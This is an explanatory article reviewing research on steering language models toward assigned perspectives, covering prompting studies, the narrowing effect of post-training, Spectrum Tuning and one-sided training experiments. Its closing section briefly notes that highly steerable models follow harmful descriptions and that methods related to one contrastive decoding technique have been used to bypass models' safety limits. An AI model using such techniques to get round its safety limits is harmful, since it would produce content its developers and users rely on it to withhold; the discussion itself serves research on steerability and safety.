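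Adding worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference in tests with smaller models, which suggests that the scoring procedure accounts for the gain. Part of the advantage came from profiles that called for low levels of every attribute, where prompted models still tended to choose kind or helpful answers. The scoring system performed about equally well on high and low targets, because the model only had to recognise an unkind answer and the formula selected the response.

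This makes the method useful for choosing among existing options, as in triage or content moderation. It can't produce a faithful answer if none of the candidates is faithful, and it takes longer than prompting because the model must score every attribute separately.

### Prompts that steer strongly but unevenly

Prompts can still have a large effect. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, sometimes during an emergency, and rated each reply from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). One prompt told the model to act as a "staunch defender" of individual rights, and another told it to act as a staunch defender of government authority. In English, switching between the two prompts moved the average rating by 3.10 points out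 of a possible 4.

The effect varied widely between models. Under the government prompt, Gemma 3 27B's answers endorsed nearly every restriction, with an average close to 5, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 2.4. The effect also varied by language. English gave the largest average shift of the three languages compared, but the smallest shift for Claude.

Samway and colleagues measured how far steering moved the models' answers but had no human group to compare those answers with, so their results can't show which model was more faithful. Both prompts told the model to put its cause "above all else", so a model that approves of almost any restriction may be following the instruction accurately. It would still poorly represent people who favour strong government, most of whom presumably object to some restrictions. Claude's resistance to steering was probably less faithful to the prompt, though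 a developer might prefer it.

Prompting does less well when models' answers are compared with those of real populations. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. They then used software to search for a better prompt, giving it the real answers to half of the questions, and the ratio fell to 1.94. By this measure, even with the better prompt, another country's answers are on average a closer match to a country's opinions than a model's are.

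Some of that gap may come from the method. A country's average answer seldom falls at the end of a scale, but a model that gives a single answer to each question can easily land there. The large improvement from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows how much an assessment of prompting can depend on the prompt. Khan and colleagues found that, even when they named no country, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. An evaluator who measures Δ with only one format could mistake such a shift for successful steering.

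Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, dealt with the problem by averaging over 300 combinations of wording, language and format for each condition. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. This questionnaire places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. Larger models adopted the requested political personas more clearly, and the personas usually remained identifiable when the language changed.

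The exception was a persona that combined left-wing economics with authoritarian social views. Excluding the smallest model, which showed no consistent direction under any persona, an average of 74% of the models' economic answers were left-leaning, as requested, but only 48% of their social answers were authoritarian, where chance is 50%. A single overall score could easily hide this difference.

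Asking the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist mostly made its default outlook milder. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for about a quarter of the propositions, down from well over half by default. But 64% of its economic answers still leaned left and 71% of its social answers still leaned libertarian, compared with 71% and 70% when Debevc and colleagues specified no political view. These percentages depend on the questionnaire's scoring, which dates from 2001, and the study didn't compare the answers with those of people who call themselves centrists.

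## What post-training does to a model's ability to be steered

Post-training may be one reason prompts steer models so unevenly, because it rewards a model for giving the answers its developers prefer. The Roadmap's experiment shows how post-training affects models' default answers.

### A narrower default

Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training with people's answers to 741 survey questions on global issues and a 120-item personality questionnaire. They measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the share of people who choose each answer, Q is the probability that the model gives each answer, and M is the average of the two, the distance is

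√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all the answers, and it grows as P moves away from M. The distance is zero when the model's answers match the people's exactly and greatest when the two have no answers in common. For scale, the distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26.

| Model | Distance from Americans' answers before post-training | After post-training |
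|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The one exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were the same model before and after post-training.

They also shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the distribution just as concentrated but randomises the answers the model favours. For both Llama 2 13B and Gemma, post-training added 0.16 to the distance from Americans' answers, with or without the shuffle. So post-training seems to have worsened the match mainly by concentrating probability on one or two answers, not by changing which answers the models favoured.

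A model with a narrower range of default answers isn't necessarily harder to steer. For example, a model that always defends eating meat when someone asks about it might still argue well as a vegan on request. The experiment didn't test steering, because its prompts didn't specify a perspective.

### Eliciting a skill and overriding an expectation

A test of steerability has to give the model some information and check whether the model uses it. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between examples that prompt a model to use an ability it already has, such as three English sentences with their French translations, and examples that give it new information. Three of a stranger's survey answers, for instance, give the model information it did not have, and they may differ from the answers it would predict for most people. Sorensen and colleagues call the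 ability to use such new information in-context steerability.

To measure it, they assembled Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks involve predicting one person's opinions, ratings or preferences. Others involve random draws from an unknown distribution, or sets of interchangeable texts such as poems in a given form. None has a single correct answer that could be determined in advance.

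The experiment used two released versions each of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. One was the pretrained model, which has had no post-training, and the other was the instruction-tuned model the developer offers for chat. Each model was given a description of the task and some examples, then predicted the next answer. The instruction-tuned models were tested with three prompt formats, and only the best result counted.

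Instruction-tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons, left it about the same in 33 and improved it in 7. On eight datasets that test general capabilities, it improved accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, made no significant difference in 13 and reduced it in 2. (Both breakdowns fall one short of the total Sorensen and colleagues give.) The instruction-tuned models could still use examples to bring out a skill, but were often worse at using them to depart from their default predictions.

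Accuracy understates the difference because it measures only a model's top answer. These are the results on two of the tasks for Gemma and for a version of it trained with Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' own method. A lower loss is better.

| What the model predicted | Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's answers to the World Values Survey | Accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
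| | Loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| One person's preferences between chatbot replies | Accuracy | 38.0% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| | Loss | 1.62 | 4.94 | 1.43 |

On the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned model picked the right answer almost as often as the pretrained one, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the pretrained model. This matters little to someone who only wants the most likely answer, but it matters more for an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf and has to judge when it can predict the user's wishes well enough to go ahead without asking.

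### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning replaces the usual post-training and starts from the pretrained model. Each training sequence comes from one source, such as one person's survey answers. It opens with a description of the source, followed by the questions and answers in random order. The model predicts each answer in turn, and training corrects only its errors on the answers. About a fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the earlier answers alone. Training makes a single pass through the data.

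For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit, in proportion to how likely each one is. For each later answer, it has more evidence about this particular person and does best by shifting its probabilities to match. Unlike RLHF, the method never rewards an answer for being the most popular.

Sorensen and colleagues then tested the models trained with Spectrum Tuning on data sources held out of training. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the pretrained models, the tuned models had lower loss in 14 and tied in one. Their accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. So Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves the pretrained model's steerability and makes its probabilities more reliable. It also makes the model easier to use. Given only a description and a question, the tuned models put over 90%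 of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the pretrained models.

The choice of training data seems to matter less for steerability than one might expect. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same format and amount of data but took it from tasks with right answers, the models predicted individuals about as well but were worse at matching the spread of answers in a population.

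All the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Sorensen and colleagues didn't optimise their models for chat. The models often ignored requirements such as "in five words" and generally scored below the instruction-tuned versions on tests of general capability. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the goals of giving the single best chat reply and being easy to steer may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each. The method has already proved useful for a specialised purpose, as the basis of Sorensen's competition-winning system for predicting individual raters.

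### Training a model toward one side

Comparing released models can't show which part of post-training reduces steerability, because developers combine training for instruction following, safety, reasoning and user preferences. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolated one part by training models toward a single perspective and testing them during training.

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday choices, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural dimensions. One dimension is how comfortable a person is with uncertainty, and a question for it asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another runs from individualism to collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to choose answers from one pole and a second copy to choose answers from the other. They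 did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, making twelve copies of each.

They ran three tests on questions the models hadn't seen in training. In the default test, the prompt named no perspective. In the steering test, the prompt stated a principle, such as putting individual choice first, and told the model to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, the model had to choose which of the two answers better fitted the same principle. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded for both poles.

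These are the averages for Llama. The last column comes from a later stage of the experiment.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: chose the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering: followed both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition: identified both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, two topics that Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. The models had evidently learned a general lean toward one pole rather than memorised particular answers.

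Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row default collapse and the change in the second steerability loss. One can happen without much of the other. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and varied how strongly training constrained the model to stay close to its original behaviour. The default collapsed almost completely in every case, but steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest constraint and fell below 25% under the weakest.

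They also used RLHF to test the Roadmap's criticism that reward models lose minority views. When they reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the reward models still favored the majority's answer on most questions. Under the strongest training pressure, Llama chose the majority's pole 93% of the time, about the same as the 92% with no preferences reversed. With 45% reversed, it still chose the majority's pole 70% of the time.

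Multiple-choice tests make the loss of steerability look more complete than it is. Dierking and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words, and another model rated how well each answer followed the instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the instruction went against the training, Llama's average rating started at 6.28 and was still 5.94 after 48 training steps. Over the same steps, its multiple-choice steerability fell from 88% to 27%. After 1,314 steps, the average rating was 4.89 and multiple-choice steerability was under 1%. By then, Llama almost never picked the option it was instructed to favor, but it could still argue for it weakly. Training used only multiple-choice questions, so part of the loss is probably specific to that format.

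### "Can't" and "won't"

When a model is instructed to answer from a perspective and doesn't, it may be unable to identify the answer that perspective calls for. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure. If the model can identify that answer but gives its trained answer anyway, they call it a "won't" failure. In their experiments, most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed a test of recognizing the perspective's answer, and only a small share were "won't" failures.

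They then trained the one-sided copies of Llama to recognise which answer matches which pole. Steerability recovered to 95%, while the default mostly stayed the same (see table). The recovery took few training steps, which suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the distinction between the poles without erasing it. It may therefore be too strong to say that these models can't be steered. A side effect of the retraining was that some copies often gave malformed answers when they had to write in their own words.

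It is less clear that failing to recognise a perspective makes a model hard to steer. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that the two tests use similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. Their figures give another reason for doubt. Before any one-sided training, Llama followed both poles on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so it must have followed some principles without passing the recognition test.

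The doubt grows when they repeat the experiment with Pew survey questions on politics, where the two sides are the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%. Practice in matching answers to perspectives seems to help, whether or not a loss of recognition caused the drop in steerability.

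### Keeping several perspectives in the default

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. For developers who want a more varied default, Dierking and colleagues add a third term to the quantity that RLHF maximises:

expected reward − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) − (1/η) KL(p‖q)

The first two terms are ordinary RLHF. They favour responses with high rewards but penalise large changes in the model's response probabilities, π, from their starting values, π₀. In the third term, p is how often the model expresses each perspective and q is how often the developer wants it to. Lowering η brings p closer to q.

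Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each perspective as RLHF would have set them. For example, if RLHF alone would produce a 95–5 split between two perspectives, the target is 50–50, and β and η are equal, the best solution is a split of about 81–19.

In stance-distribution matching, the practical version of Dierking and colleagues' method, another language model rates the perspective of each response, and training compares the ratings across many questions with the target. A model can therefore do well by answering each question one-sidedly, as long as the sides balance out across questions. In two small trials, the model's answers moved closer to the target on one dimension, while training for reward pushed them to one pole of another dimension. The method controls the model's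 default responses, but Dierking and colleagues leave open whether it also preserves steerability.

### Released models and safety limits

One-sided training is an extreme case because it never rewards a model for following a stated principle, whereas developers normally train models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 mini was already a post-trained commercial model when Dierking and colleagues began, and it was highly steerable, so ordinary post-training had evidently not stopped it from following simple, opposing principles. The results are a more direct warning to a company that trains a released model further on its own views, since each one-sided run used only about 240 questions.

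This is compatible with the losses Sorensen and colleagues found. Most of their tasks require a model to work out an unfamiliar pattern from examples, while Dierking and colleagues' prompts state the principle outright. An instruction-tuned model may follow a stated principle well and still be poor at inferring one person's outlook from a few answers.

Stated instructions also fail when they conflict with a model's role as a helpful assistant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer school maths problems as a student who is bad at maths. It got 91% of them right, compared with 92.5% when they told it to be a good student. They then computed the model's score for each possible next token twice, once with the persona in the prompt and once with a standard assistant prompt, and exaggerated the difference:

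new score = persona score + α × (persona score − assistant score)

With α at 0, this is ordinary prompting. With α at 1, the weak student's accuracy fell to 31.5% and the strong student's only to 90%. With α at 2, they fell to 11% and 75.5%, so raising α further also hurt the persona that was supposed to do well. Low accuracy doesn't show that the model makes the mistakes a real struggling student would make. But the method only amplifies a difference that the prompt already produces, so the original failure looks more like a failure to use an existing ability than a lack of ability.

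Developers sometimes want a model to refuse to be steered. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning try to follow any description, even a harmful one. Pretrained models do too, which is one reason developers may keep capable ones private. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model where possible when steering to a particular user matters, but they acknowledge that many companies restrict access to theirs. They ask whether a company can offer a very steerable model and still maintain its safety constraints. They expect that developers could extend Spectrum Tuning to include refusals, but they haven't tried it. Dong and colleagues' technique carries a similar risk, since other researchers have used related methods to bypass models' safety limits. It also needs the model's token scores, so they tested it only on models with downloadable weights.

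Testing whether a model can recognize the answer a given perspective would produce, separately from whether it can be steered to write that answer, helps to distinguish a safety limit from a lost ability. A model may be working as its developer intended if it can identify a hateful answer but refuses to write one. Failing to recognize which answer a conservative would give is a defect, because no safety limit requires it.
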